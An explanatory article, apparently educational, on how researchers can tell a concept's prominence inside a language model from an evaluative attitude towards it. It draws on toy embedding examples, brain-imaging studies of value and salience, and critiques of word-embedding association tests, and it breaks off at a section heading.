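# Telling concept salience from evaluative attitude inside language models

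## What it means for a concept to be prominent in a model, and to be favoured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It represents words and passages as long lists of numbers. Researchers study these numbers to find out how a model represents a concept, such as a country, a profession or a disease. Often they want to know whether the model represents the concept as good or bad. They ask this about groups of people when studying social bias, and about the options a model chooses between when studying how models make decisions.

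A concept can be prominent in a model without the model treating it as good. Newspapers and history books are full of war, so a model that learned from them will have a detailed and easily triggered representation of war, but that doesn't mean the model favours it. Salience is how prominent a concept is in a model, regardless of whether the model treats it as good or bad. An evaluative attitude is a representation of something as good or bad, as a thing to pursue or avoid, and it need not involve any feeling. The two are hard to separate in practice because researchers look for both with the same tools, most of which respond to both.

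### Vectors, probes and steering

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word or a text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of them labelled. For a toy model, suppose there were only two, the first growing with how much people write about a thing and the second running from bad to good. "Holiday" might then be (4, 3) and "war" (4, −3). All the figures in this toy model are invented, but they are enough to show how each tool works.

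Cosine similarity measures how alike two vectors are by the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For "holiday" and "war" it is (16 − 9) / (5 × 5) = 0.28. The two words are mildly alike by this measure because their first numbers are the same, even though their second numbers are opposite.

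Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If the stream holds (4, −3) at the word "war" and a layer adds (0, 1), the next layer receives (4, −2). Layers can add information from the context this way, so "war" can have a different vector in "the end of the war" than in "the start of the war".

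A direction is a line through this space along which some property varies. Along the direction (0, 1), "holiday" has a reading of 3 and "war" has a reading of −3. Along (1, 0), both have a reading of 4.

Researchers don't know the right direction in a real model, so they estimate it from examples with a linear probe. They collect the vectors that a model produces on many texts (its activations), label each with the property of interest, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·x + b* is as close as possible to the label for each vector *x*. Weights of (0, 1) would recover the good-to-bad scale of the toy model exactly, but fitted weights are seldom that exact. With weights of (0.6, 0.8), for example, the probe gives "holiday" a score of 4.8 and "war" a score of 0.

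A probe shows only that some information can be read from a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. The size and sign of what they add is called the dose. For example, adding four times (0, 1) at the word "war" changes the activation there from (4, −3) to (4, 1).

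### Four ways of being prominent

The most familiar kind of salience is frequency, the number of times a concept appears in the training text. Frequency is a property of the text, but it also affects the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows this for factual relations, such as the one between France and its capital, Paris. Whether a model encodes such a relation linearly is strongly correlated with how often the two terms occur together in the training text, and this holds throughout training. A probe may therefore give a weak reading for an obscure concept simply because the concept appeared too rarely for the model to form a clean representation of it. Researchers studying attitudes could easily mistake that weak reading for indifference.

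Centrality is how close a concept's vector is to the average of all vectors, or to the vectors of general words such as "person". A central concept's vector has a fairly high cosine similarity to almost all other vectors, including those of pleasant words.

Activation strength depends on the text the model is processing and can change within a sentence, unlike frequency and centrality, which hardly change from one prompt to the next. For example, "kwashiorkor", a form of severe malnutrition, is a rare word, but in the middle of a medical article about it, the concept is strongly active at nearly every position.

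The last form of prominence is readiness to be said, the probability that the model will produce the word next. After "He smoked all his life and died of lung", the word "cancer" is close to certain. That probability comes from the sentence and does not indicate approval. Readiness also differs from activation strength, since a model can process a long passage on a subject even when the next word is unlikely to name it.

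### Four things "favoured" can mean

"Favoured" is at least as ambiguous as "prominent". It may refer to a word's valence, its place on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Psychologists measure valence by asking people to rate individual words without context, and "war" gets a low rating.

Evaluative attitude may refer to the sentiment of a text. "The war is over and everyone is coming home" is a happy sentence, even though it contains the unpleasant word "war".

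"Favoured" may refer to the attitude of a character or speaker. In "The arms dealer grinned, because the war would make him rich", the dealer welcomes the war. The word "war" keeps its low valence, and the sentence as a whole is hardly favourable to either the war or the dealer. A model that follows the story still has to represent the dealer's pleasure to predict what he does next.

Or it may refer to an evaluation that guides the model's own choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluative representation as one of how favourable an object is to the model in its current context. For example, a model may represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. The context matters because a chatbot plays a persona, by default a helpful assistant, and may reject in one role what it favours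 in another.

These four can all differ for the same word at the same moment. A direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words is evidence about word valence, but conclusions about any of the other three require further evidence.

### Why prominence alone settles nothing

Prominence and attitude can combine in four ways. "Holiday" is prominent and liked, while "war" and "cancer" are prominent and disliked. "Petrichor" is an obscure word for a pleasant thing, the smell of rain on dry ground, and "kwashiorkor" is both obscure and bad. For one word from each combination, the table shows the word's cosine similarity in the toy model to the average of the four vectors, (2.5, 0), and its score on the imperfect probe with weights (0.6, 0.8).

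| Word | Prominence | Attitude | Vector | Similarity to the average | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holiday | prominent | liked | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| petrichor | obscure | liked | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| war | prominent | disliked | (4, −3) | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| kwashiorkor | obscure | disliked | (1, −3) | 0.32 | −1.8 |

Similarity to the average does not measure liking, since "holiday" and "war" score the same. But someone who compared only "holiday" with "kwashiorkor" would find the prominent, pleasant word far ahead and could easily mistake centrality for a measure of approval. Adding "war" or "petrichor" to the comparison prevents this mistake, because "war" is prominent but unpleasant and "petrichor" is pleasant but obscure.

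The probe is a more realistic case because it picks up attitude, scoring both liked words above both disliked ones. But it also scores "war" 1.8 points higher than the equally bad "kwashiorkor", and "holiday" 1.8 points higher than the equally good "petrichor". Both differences come entirely from prominence. If a researcher used this probe to compare two groups of people, one written about far more than the other, the better-known group would appear better liked.

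### A rising line and a U

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in the brain well before it arose with language models. In decision research, an item's value is how desirable it is, and its salience is how important it is, whether good or bad. People pay more attention to food they love than to food they are lukewarm about, and they become more aroused and readier to move. So in an experiment that uses only attractive items, a brain area that tracks attention will look the same as one that tracks value. Earlier studies had found that activity rises with value in the primary visual cortex and in areas that prepare movement, though neither is an obvious place for the brain to represent preferences.

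Including bad things as well as good ones makes it possible to tell value from salience. A value signal rises steadily from very bad to very good, while a salience signal is high at both ends and low in the middle. For example, if value takes the levels −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and salience is the magnitude of each level (2, 1, 1 and 2), the correlation between them is zero. If only the good things are included, the value and salience levels are identical (1 and 2), so no analysis could tell them apart.

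Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, based an experiment on this idea. They scanned the brains of 20 people while showing them pictures of 60 foods. Half were foods most people like, such as potato chips and candy bars, and half were foods most people don't, such as liverwurst and baby food. Participants had up to two seconds per picture to say whether they would eat the food after the session, answering "Strong No", "No", "Yes" or "Strong Yes". To make the answers binding, the experimenters drew one trial at random at the end, and the participant had to eat the food shown if they had said yes to it.

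The researchers coded the answers from −2 to +2 for value, and as 1 or 2 for salience. They then fitted both codes to the scanner signal at once, so that each could explain only the variation that the other did not. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the rostral anterior cingulate and the posterior cingulate rose with value and was unrelated to salience. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the supplementary motor area, the posterior insula and two other regions followed the U-shaped pattern, with no significant difference between "Strong Yes" and "Strong No". Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the cuneus, a visual area, varied with both value and salience.

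If a signal adds value and salience in equal parts, its readings for the four levels from worst to best are 0, 0, 2 and 4, so it is flat across the bad items and rises across the good ones. Anyone who tested only good items would see a perfect value signal. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, a review of the field, describes such codes as "hybrid", and a direction in a language model could also be a hybrid.

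Litt and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their salience code. They assumed that a loved food and a hated one are equally salient. The code also combines attention, arousal and preparation for movement, which the experiment could not separate. And it leaves out reasons a food can draw attention that are unrelated to its value, such as familiarity.

The second classic study examines the pattern of activity across many small volumes of brain tissue instead of a region's average activity, which is closer to what a probe does. Kahnt, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, gave people cues that predicted good or bad outcomes, which the participants could do nothing to earn or avoid. They wanted to settle a dispute about the posterior parietal cortex, where researchers had reported value signals until recordings from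 monkeys suggested that the neurons there signal salience instead. They found both, with value in the upper part and salience in the lower. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the patterns for the value of good outcomes resembled those for bad ones, as they should if the region places everything on one scale.

Later work has used the same test but only partly agrees on which regions track value and which track salience. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, scanned 18 people who were expecting money, losses, pictures of pleasant faces or electric shocks. They too found value in the orbitofrontal cortex and a mixture of value and salience in the ventral striatum. But the rostral anterior cingulate, a value region in the food experiment, showed mainly a U-shaped response. They also found that activity patterns in two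 well-known value areas carried the outcome's category, such as money or shock, as well as its value, so one region can represent both what a thing is and how good or bad it is.

The sharpest version of the test comes from Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*. They had scans of three people, about 18 hours each, smelling 160 odours. They trained a decoder, the brain-imaging counterpart of a probe, to predict pleasantness from unpleasant odours only, and then tried it on pleasant ones. There are three possible outcomes:

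- Predictions above chance mean that good and bad share a single scale of value.
- Predictions at chance, in a region where decoders do work within each half, mean that it has separate codes for good and bad.
- Predictions below chance mean salience. Among bad smells, the decoder learned that a stronger response goes with a worse smell. Very pleasant smells also provoke a strong response, so the decoder ranks them last.

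In the orbitofrontal cortex, predicted pleasantness correlated negatively with actual pleasantness, a sign of salience. This contradicts the 2014 finding from a team that also included Kahnt. However, the correlation was small (−0.07) and rests on three people, and smells may work differently from money, which the earlier study used. Another result from the same data should worry anyone who relies on probes. A decoder trained on the full range of odours predicted signed pleasantness better than chance in every region studied, including the orbitofrontal cortex. On that evidence alone, the orbitofrontal cortex would have seemed to encode value. The researchers suspect that such a decoder can succeed by using only the crude difference between good and bad smells, without any graded scale.

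Language models also have both signed and unsigned structure. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) maps emotions onto a plane according to the distances between their internal representations in two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The map is V-shaped, with neutral emotions at the point and positive and negative emotions along separate arms. Horizontal position on such a map is signed and height is unsigned, so a direction that followed height would give delight and terror similar scores. The map agrees with human ratings of valence and arousal (how stirred up a person feels) in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

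The signed part, valence, seems to be the larger one. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the main axis of variation among emotion steering vectors lines up with valence, with a correlation of 0.89 at the best-reported layer, and arousal is spread over lesser axes. The valence scores were the model's own ratings of 27 emotion words, so this is evidence that a valence scale exists inside the model, but it is little evidence of what the model would choose. Arousal is also a poor proxy for salience in the neuroscientists' sense, since sadness, for example, is very unpleasant but low in arousal.

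### Four checks

The U-shape test needs some changes before it can be used on language models. The brain studies define salience as the size of the value, so it must be equal at both ends of the scale. Frequency, centrality and readiness to be said need not be. If pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones in some set, a signal that tracks only frequency will rise from bad to good and look like value. Evidence that a model favours something therefore has to be checked against four questions.

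1. **Does the reading reverse sign for bad things?** A prominent bad concept should fall below a neutral one, on the far side from the good. It is not enough for "war" to score a little lower than "holiday". This requires a neutral reference point, which many measures lack, and bad examples that are as strong as the good ones.

2. **Does it survive matching on salience?** "Holiday" against "war" is a fair comparison in the toy model, and so is "petrichor" against "kwashiorkor". Where matched pairs are scarce, researchers can enter salience as a second variable, as Litt and colleagues did, and see what the attitude measure still explains. Matching on frequency leaves the other three kinds of salience free to vary.

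3. **Does it change when only the attitude changes?** "The council praised the dam" and "The council condemned the dam" have the same subject, and the dam is equally prominent in both. A reading of attitude at the dam should move between them, and a reading of the topic should stay put. What the result shows depends on whose attitude the experimenter changed. Here it is the council's.

4. **Does it move choice?** Steering along the direction should alter what the model picks when it has alternatives. Salience can imitate this, since a vector that makes a word likelier to come out will also make the model name that option more often. Asking the model which option to discard separates the two: a vector that only promotes the word will still make the model name it more, while one that makes the option look better should make the model name it less.

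## Measuring attitude by similarity to pleasant and unpleasant words

The simplest way to look for an attitude in word vectors is to compare a word with a list of pleasant words and a list of unpleasant ones. If "rose" is more similar to "love" and "gift" than to "filth" and "poison", it has a pleasant association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this comparison into a statistical test, the Word Embedding Association Test. They modelled it on a reaction-time test for people, and psychologists had already debated whether that test measures attitudes or salience.

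### From word lists to an effect size

The test needs four word lists. Two contain target words, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects. The other two contain attribute words, with 25 pleasant ones (such as "love", "rainbow" and "diploma") and 25 unpleasant ones (such as "filth", "cancer" and "prison"). Caliskan and colleagues took all their lists from earlier psychology studies, so they couldn't pick words to suit the result they expected.

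The association of one target word *w* is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant words, *A*, minus its average cosine similarity to the unpleasant words, *B*:

*s(w, A, B)* = mean of cos(*w, a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w, b*) over *B*

The table works this out for two flowers and two insects, using made-up cosines.

| Target | love | gift | filth | poison | Association *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
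| rose | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| flea | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the average associations of the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation of *s* across all the target words. The flowers average 0.20, the insects average −0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so *d* = 0.40 / 0.224 = 1.79. The highest possible value is 2, and psychologists conventionally call values of 0.8 or more large.

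A permutation test then checks whether an arbitrary division of the same words would do as well. There are six ways to choose which two of the four words count as "flowers". Only the true division gives a difference as large as 0.40, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is far from significant. With 25 words in each list there are about 126 trillion divisions, and a consistent difference can reach a very small *p*-value. (The article's prose describes a reshuffling of the attribute words, but its formula reshuffles the targets, as here.)

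Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other in 840 billion words of web text. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 and a *p*-value below 10⁻⁷. When they compared 32 first names typical of European Americans with 32 typical of African Americans, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. The corresponding effect sizes in people were 1.35 for flowers and insects and 1.17 for names, but they aren't comparable with the vector results because the sample consists of people in the human test and words in the vector test. A small *p*-value in the vector test means that the difference holds across the words on the lists.

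### The dispute over the human test

This method adapts the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and two co-authors introduced in 1998. People sort words on a screen using two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the experimenter swaps the pairings. People are much faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and the usual explanation is that they associate flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones.

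Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura offered a different explanation in *Underlying processes in the implicit association test* (2004). One category in each pair may stand out, like a figure against a background. For example, insects may stand out against flowers, and unpleasant words against pleasant ones. If so, sorting is easier when the two categories that stand out share a key, even for someone who has no opinion about insects.

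Rothermund and Wentura's first two series of experiments used neutral categories that differed in salience but had no association with each other. In some of these experiments, they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with real words and meaningless letter strings. The effects were about as large as in the standard test and correlated about as well with people's descriptions of themselves. In a third series, they changed which category stood out and left the associations alone, and the effect reversed. In a fourth, they changed the valence of the target categories and held salience constant, and the effect did not change.

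In *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and colleagues (2005) accepted that salience could contribute to test scores but thought that the meaning of the categories mattered much more. Their main evidence was that scores differ in the expected direction between groups such as smokers and non-smokers, and correlate with self-reported attitudes, at 0.24 on average in one meta-analysis. Some of the disagreement was about what "association" means.

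They also ran an experiment with 30 students, printing the insect words in bright red for half of them and the flower words for the other half. If unpleasant words stand out more than pleasant ones, red insects should strengthen the usual effect and red flowers should weaken it. Students responded faster when insects were paired with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, by 384 milliseconds when the insects were red and by 440 milliseconds when the flowers were red. The difference between these figures was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to that predicted under the salience account.

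Rothermund, Wentura and De Houwer (2005), in *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Account of the Implicit Association Test*, replied that the students could ignore the colour because the task didn't depend on it, and that the colour had to compete with a strong existing difference in salience between insects and flowers. Salience could also produce the correlations with self-reports, because people with different attitudes tend to see different things, which changes what stands out to them. In Rothermund and Wentura's own data, such correlations shrank or vanished after controlling for salience.

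Both sides also discussed an experiment by Mierke and Klauer (2003), in which all the red shapes were small and all the blue ones large. People were faster when "red" and "small" shared a key, and the effect reversed for a second group who saw small blue shapes and large red ones. Greenwald and colleagues pointed out that salience could not explain this, since the colours and sizes were the same for both groups. But people have no prior attitude linking redness to smallness, so the experiment also shows that an effect can arise without one. Later work, including the six experiments in *Discriminating between the Effects of Valence and Salience*, has tried to separate the influence of salience from that of attitude within the test. How much salience contributes to a typical score remained in dispute, but neither side held that attitudes were the only possible source of a score.

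### What the dispute means for word vectors

Rothermund and Wentura's explanation depends on attention, which a table of word vectors doesn't have. But the vector test has the same design as the human one, and that design alone can make the result misleading. A positive result means that the first target list is associated with the pleasant words and the second with the unpleasant words. Any property that divides the lists in the same way can produce this result, even if it has nothing to do with liking.

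Grammar can be such a property. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, tested seven languages for the stereotype that links men with science. In Polish, the result went against the stereotype. They found that most of the science words on the Polish list were grammatically feminine nouns. After they removed the grammatical gender direction from the vectors, the result moved towards the stereotype.

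Subtracting one average from the other protects the test against the simplest effect of salience. If "wasp" in the table were a more central word, with all four cosines higher by 0.20, its association would still be −0.10, because the increase cancels out. But if the pleasant words are more central or more common than the unpleasant ones, a prominent target may gain more similarity to them. If only the cosines with "love" and "gift" rose by 0.20, the association of "wasp" would go from −0.10 to 0.10, and the word would appear pleasant.

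The permutation test does not help here. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) presents it as a safeguard against large effects caused by how the vectors happen to be distributed, and it does rule out a chance division of the target words. But if every flower on the list were more common than every insect, the true division would still stand out from the random ones. The effect size is also a problem, because according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the association test systematically overestimates bias.

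A better control would follow Rothermund and Wentura, who replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in their experiments with neutral categories that differed in salience. For word vectors, a researcher could use a list of common neutral words and a list of rare ones. If flowers and insects differed as much on these lists as on the pleasant and unpleasant ones, the original result would be poor evidence that they differ in valence.

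### Checking the scores against human ratings

Another way to validate the method is to score single words and compare the scores with human ratings. A word's score is its association divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. The score is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2.0 for "rose" and 0.10 / 0.07 = 1.4 for "daisy". The association for "rose" is three times that for "daisy", but its score is only about 1.4 times as high because the score depends on the consistency of the association as well as its strength.

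Toney-Wails and Caliskan used this version, with the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, to build the ValNorm benchmark. It scores every word in a psychological word list and correlates the scores with people's pleasantness ratings. On 399 English words that college students had rated, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88 for seven sets of word vectors. Across seven languages, it ranged from 0.73 in Turkish to 0.87 in English. Vectors trained on English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990 gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, even though the ratings date from 1986.

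This is good evidence that the method picks up valence and not only prominence. It is weaker evidence that the method can detect fine differences, because most of the 399 words are either very pleasant or very unpleasant. A measure that separated only the two extremes would do well on them, and the researchers suspect the same of the odour decoder in the brain study by Sagar and colleagues. A comparison between two groups of people, or two brands, usually depends on much smaller differences than the one between "loyalty" and "hatred".

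More recent work supports the finding that valence is similar across languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares directions for valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) in English, Polish and French word vectors. The valence directions were the hardest to tell apart, especially between English and Polish. The remaining differences had as much to do with subject matter as with approval. Words about talent and education lay towards the Polish side and words about accusation and suspicion towards the English side, while the comparisons with French included many plant names, technical terms and proper names.

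### Words in context

GloVe gives each word one vector. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but its layers then change that vector to fit the context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 starting vectors of the transformer RoBERTa into 200 clusters by similarity. One cluster contained "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", and another contained "fantastic", "amazing" and "magnificent". But a third contained "excitement" along with "frustration", "sadness" and "anxiety". These words name emotional states, and here that shared subject affected the grouping more than the difference between good and bad.

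Cosine similarity becomes unreliable in the later layers. In the top layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, almost any two vectors have a cosine above 0.99 because a few of their components are far larger than the rest. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, put each word after "This is" and compared its valence score with human ratings. The correlation in the top layer was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.76 after they removed the few dominant components, so the original vectors did contain valence information.

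They also put words into sentences that clashed with them, such as one saying that something most people find horrible is very pleasant to think of. At the eighth of the model's twelve layers, the correlation with the words' own ratings was within 0.01 of that for the neutral "This is" sentence. By the eleventh layer it had fallen to 0.55, compared with about 0.76 for the neutral sentence. A late-layer vector therefore mixes the word's valence with the attitude the sentence expresses, and researchers have to work out which of the two the score reflects.

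*Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context* (Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan, 2023) replaced cosine with a fitted direction. It trained a support vector classifier, which finds the boundary with the widest possible gap between two groups, on a model's vectors for the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The line at right angles to this boundary is the maximum-margin valence direction. A word's score is its position along that direction, *v·u / u·u*, where *v* is the word's vector and *u* is the direction. The classifier can give little weight to a very large coordinate if it doesn't help separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones, whereas cosine always includes it.

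The table shows the ValNorm correlation in the top layer of five models.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The advantage is largest where cosine similarity fails. At layer 12 of 24 in GPT-Neo, the correlations are 0.82 and 0.85, so the choice of method hardly matters there.

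Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues then used the new direction to measure social bias. They generated 4,096 sentence fragments, each of which gave twelve descriptions of a person, such as young or old, affluent or destitute, and Christian or Muslim, and ended in the word "person". They measured the valence at "person" and compared fragments that differed in a single description. This comparison is better controlled than the original test because the measured word is always the same. Averaged over the five models, "person" was more pleasant after "cisgender" than after "transgender", with an effect size of 0.60. The effect size was 0.48 for "affluent" over "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" over "homosexual".

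The descriptions still differ in frequency, but a simple advantage for common words can't explain all of these results. "Cisgender" is about twenty times rarer than "transgender" in the collection of English books the researchers checked, yet it came out as more pleasant in all five models. "Christian" is about fourteen times as common as "Muslim", but "Muslim" came out as more pleasant in three of the models.

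There are other reasons to interpret the results cautiously. The effect for "young" over "old" was 0.50 in GPT-Neo and −0.68 in ALBERT, so it depends heavily on the model. One of the largest effects, 1.22 for "cisgender" over "transgender", comes from RoBERTa, the model whose valence direction agrees least with human ratings. And in GPT-Neo the average score was below zero for all 24 descriptions, including "smart" and "affluent". That may be because every fragment combined several descriptions, many of them unpleasant, or because zero on this scale isn't neutral. Either way, the scores can rank descriptions, but showing that the model represents any of them as bad would require a tested neutral point.

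### Pleasant associations and preferences

A word's vector depends on the words that appear near it in text, and people write about things for many reasons besides liking them. The unpleasant list includes "sickness", "death" and "cancer", so a word like "chemotherapy" is likely to get a poor score, although most people would want the treatment if they needed it. The method can also pick up facts rather than attitudes. When Caliskan and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with female and male ones, the GloVe scores of 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women working in them in the United States.

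*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) tested how closely these associations match people's attitudes. It used about 200,000 responses to 95 versions of the human test, on pairs such as dogs and cats, or astrology and science. The original vector test explained 13% of the variation in average scores across the 95 pairs. A regression trained on people's valence ratings of thousands of words explained 26%. The same method trained on arousal ratings did much worse, which suggests that the first regression was picking up valence and not just how stirring a word is.

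The regression was less successful at predicting what people said about their own attitudes. Of eleven such measures, it best predicted people's beliefs about how their culture regards the two things, explaining 13% of the variation. Its relationship with how much people personally liked the two things was not statistically significant. It also got some pairs wrong, predicting a preference for Pepsi over Coke when people's scores showed the opposite. Bhatia and Walasek suspect this is because "coke" is also the name of a drug and a fuel.

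Association and preference are even less closely linked in a model than in a person. GloVe, a fixed table of numbers that cannot choose anything, reproduces the human results for flowers, insects and names. The same pattern in a chatbot is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot would choose a flower over an insect or treat one applicant better than another.

Associations can affect a system's decisions only if the system uses them. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the 2017 article, describes a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the valence of their words. With the GloVe vectors, the program would give a review a lower rating if an African American name replaced a European American one. Researchers can see in the program's code how associations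 affect its ratings, but they need experiments to find out whether associations affect a language model's output.

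## How word frequency passes for attitude

An association test can make a group look disliked simply because people seldom write about it. This happens when the pleasant words on the test's lists are more common than the unpleasant ones and the embedding places words of similar frequency close together. A rarely mentioned name then sits nearer the unpleasant words, even if nobody has written anything bad about the people who have it.

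Suppose each word is a vector of two numbers, the first running from rare (−1) to common (+1) and the second from bad to good. A typical pleasant word is at (0.8, 0.6) and a typical unpleasant word is at (0.6, −0.8), so the unpleasant word is slightly rarer. Every vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two words is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

A neutral common word at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to the pleasant word and 0.6 to the unpleasant one, so its association is +0.2. A neutral rare word at (−1, 0) has similarities of −0.8 and −0.6, so its association is −0.2. Both words are neutral, but their associations have opposite signs.

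For any word at (*x, y*), the association is (0.8*x* + 0.6*y*) − (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*) = 0.2*x* + 1.4*y*. Valence has seven times the weight of frequency, so the test still distinguishes "loyalty" from "hatred". But names differ little in valence and a lot in frequency, so the test can rank them in the wrong order. A common, slightly unpleasant name at (0.995, −0.1) scores about +0.06, while a rare, slightly pleasant name at (−0.995, 0.1) scores about −0.06.

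### Are pleasant words more common?

*Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) found that the common vocabulary of ten languages contains more positive words than negative ones. Native speakers rated about 100,000 common words from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), and the median rating was above the neutral score of 5 in all 24 collections of text. The ratings hardly depended on how common the words were, typically falling by only about 0.1 of a point over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking. Researchers have cited the study as evidence that people use positive words more often than negative ones, which is a slightly different claim.

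Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) provide better support in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*. They took lists of emotional words that psychologists had already rated in English, German and Spanish, and looked up each word's frequency in a trillion words of web text. Pleasant words tended to be more common, with correlations of 0.22 in English, 0.14 in German and 0.24 in Spanish. The correlations were stronger, between 0.33 and 0.40, with the logarithm of frequency. The pattern has plenty of exceptions. For example, "party" and "sunrise" are rated equally pleasant, but "party" is about twenty times as common.

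Garcia and colleagues also checked whether word frequency follows emotional strength. When they ignored the sign of the valence, the correlation with log frequency was close to zero in English and only slightly above 0.1 in magnitude in the other two languages. Frequency therefore rises from bad to good, so the U-shape test from the brain experiments won't distinguish it from attitude.

Garcia and colleagues objected that an earlier English study by the Dodds group had used an online survey with too few checks, and that people tend to give agreeable answers in such surveys. But the two sets of results may be compatible, because Dodds and colleagues rated the most common words in each language, whatever they meant, while Garcia and colleagues used lists that psychologists had chosen to cover the full range from unpleasant to pleasant. An association test uses words like those on Garcia's lists.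 For any particular test, the relevant frequencies are those of the words on its own lists, which researchers can count.

### Black names in American tweets

A study of Twitter provides one example of the problem. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied whether the language people use in a city reveals how prejudiced it is. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, excluding areas with fewer than 500,000 tweets.

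They first trained Word2Vec, a method that learns word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, on a mixed sample from all the areas. For each area, they then continued training on 500,000 tweets from that area to produce a separate set of vectors. They ran the association test on each set, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. A high score meant that the vectors associated Black names less with pleasantness than white names.

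They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus. Implicit bias was the area's average result on the human association test, and explicit bias was how much more warmly people said they felt towards European Americans than towards African Americans. Surveys measured racial resentment and white people's opposition to affirmative action. Residential segregation was the share of a group that would have to move to eliminate segregation in the area.

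The table gives the association between the test score and each measure, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
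| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The test score was related to all five measures, both without controls and after the researchers controlled for poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and region. Many studies would have stopped there and concluded that tweets reveal local prejudice.

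However, areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action or more segregation had lower anti-Black scores. This is hard to explain if the score measures prejudice, but makes more sense if it measures how rare Black names are in an area's tweets. The Black share of the population explains more than half of the variation in the Black share of names. It is also related to many of the measures of animus, though not necessarily in the same direction for each.

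When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of names that were Black, none of the five associations was significant. The association with implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06. They concluded that the association test had been a noisy measure of how common Black names were.

That conclusion is well supported for implicit bias but less so for segregation, where the coefficient stayed at −0.12 under all three sets of controls even as it lost significance. The sample of 214 areas is also too small to distinguish the remaining coefficient for explicit bias, 0.10, from zero with any confidence. The study only compared areas that already differed in many ways. To show that frequency alone can produce an association, researchers have to remove every other possible cause.

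### Shuffling the words

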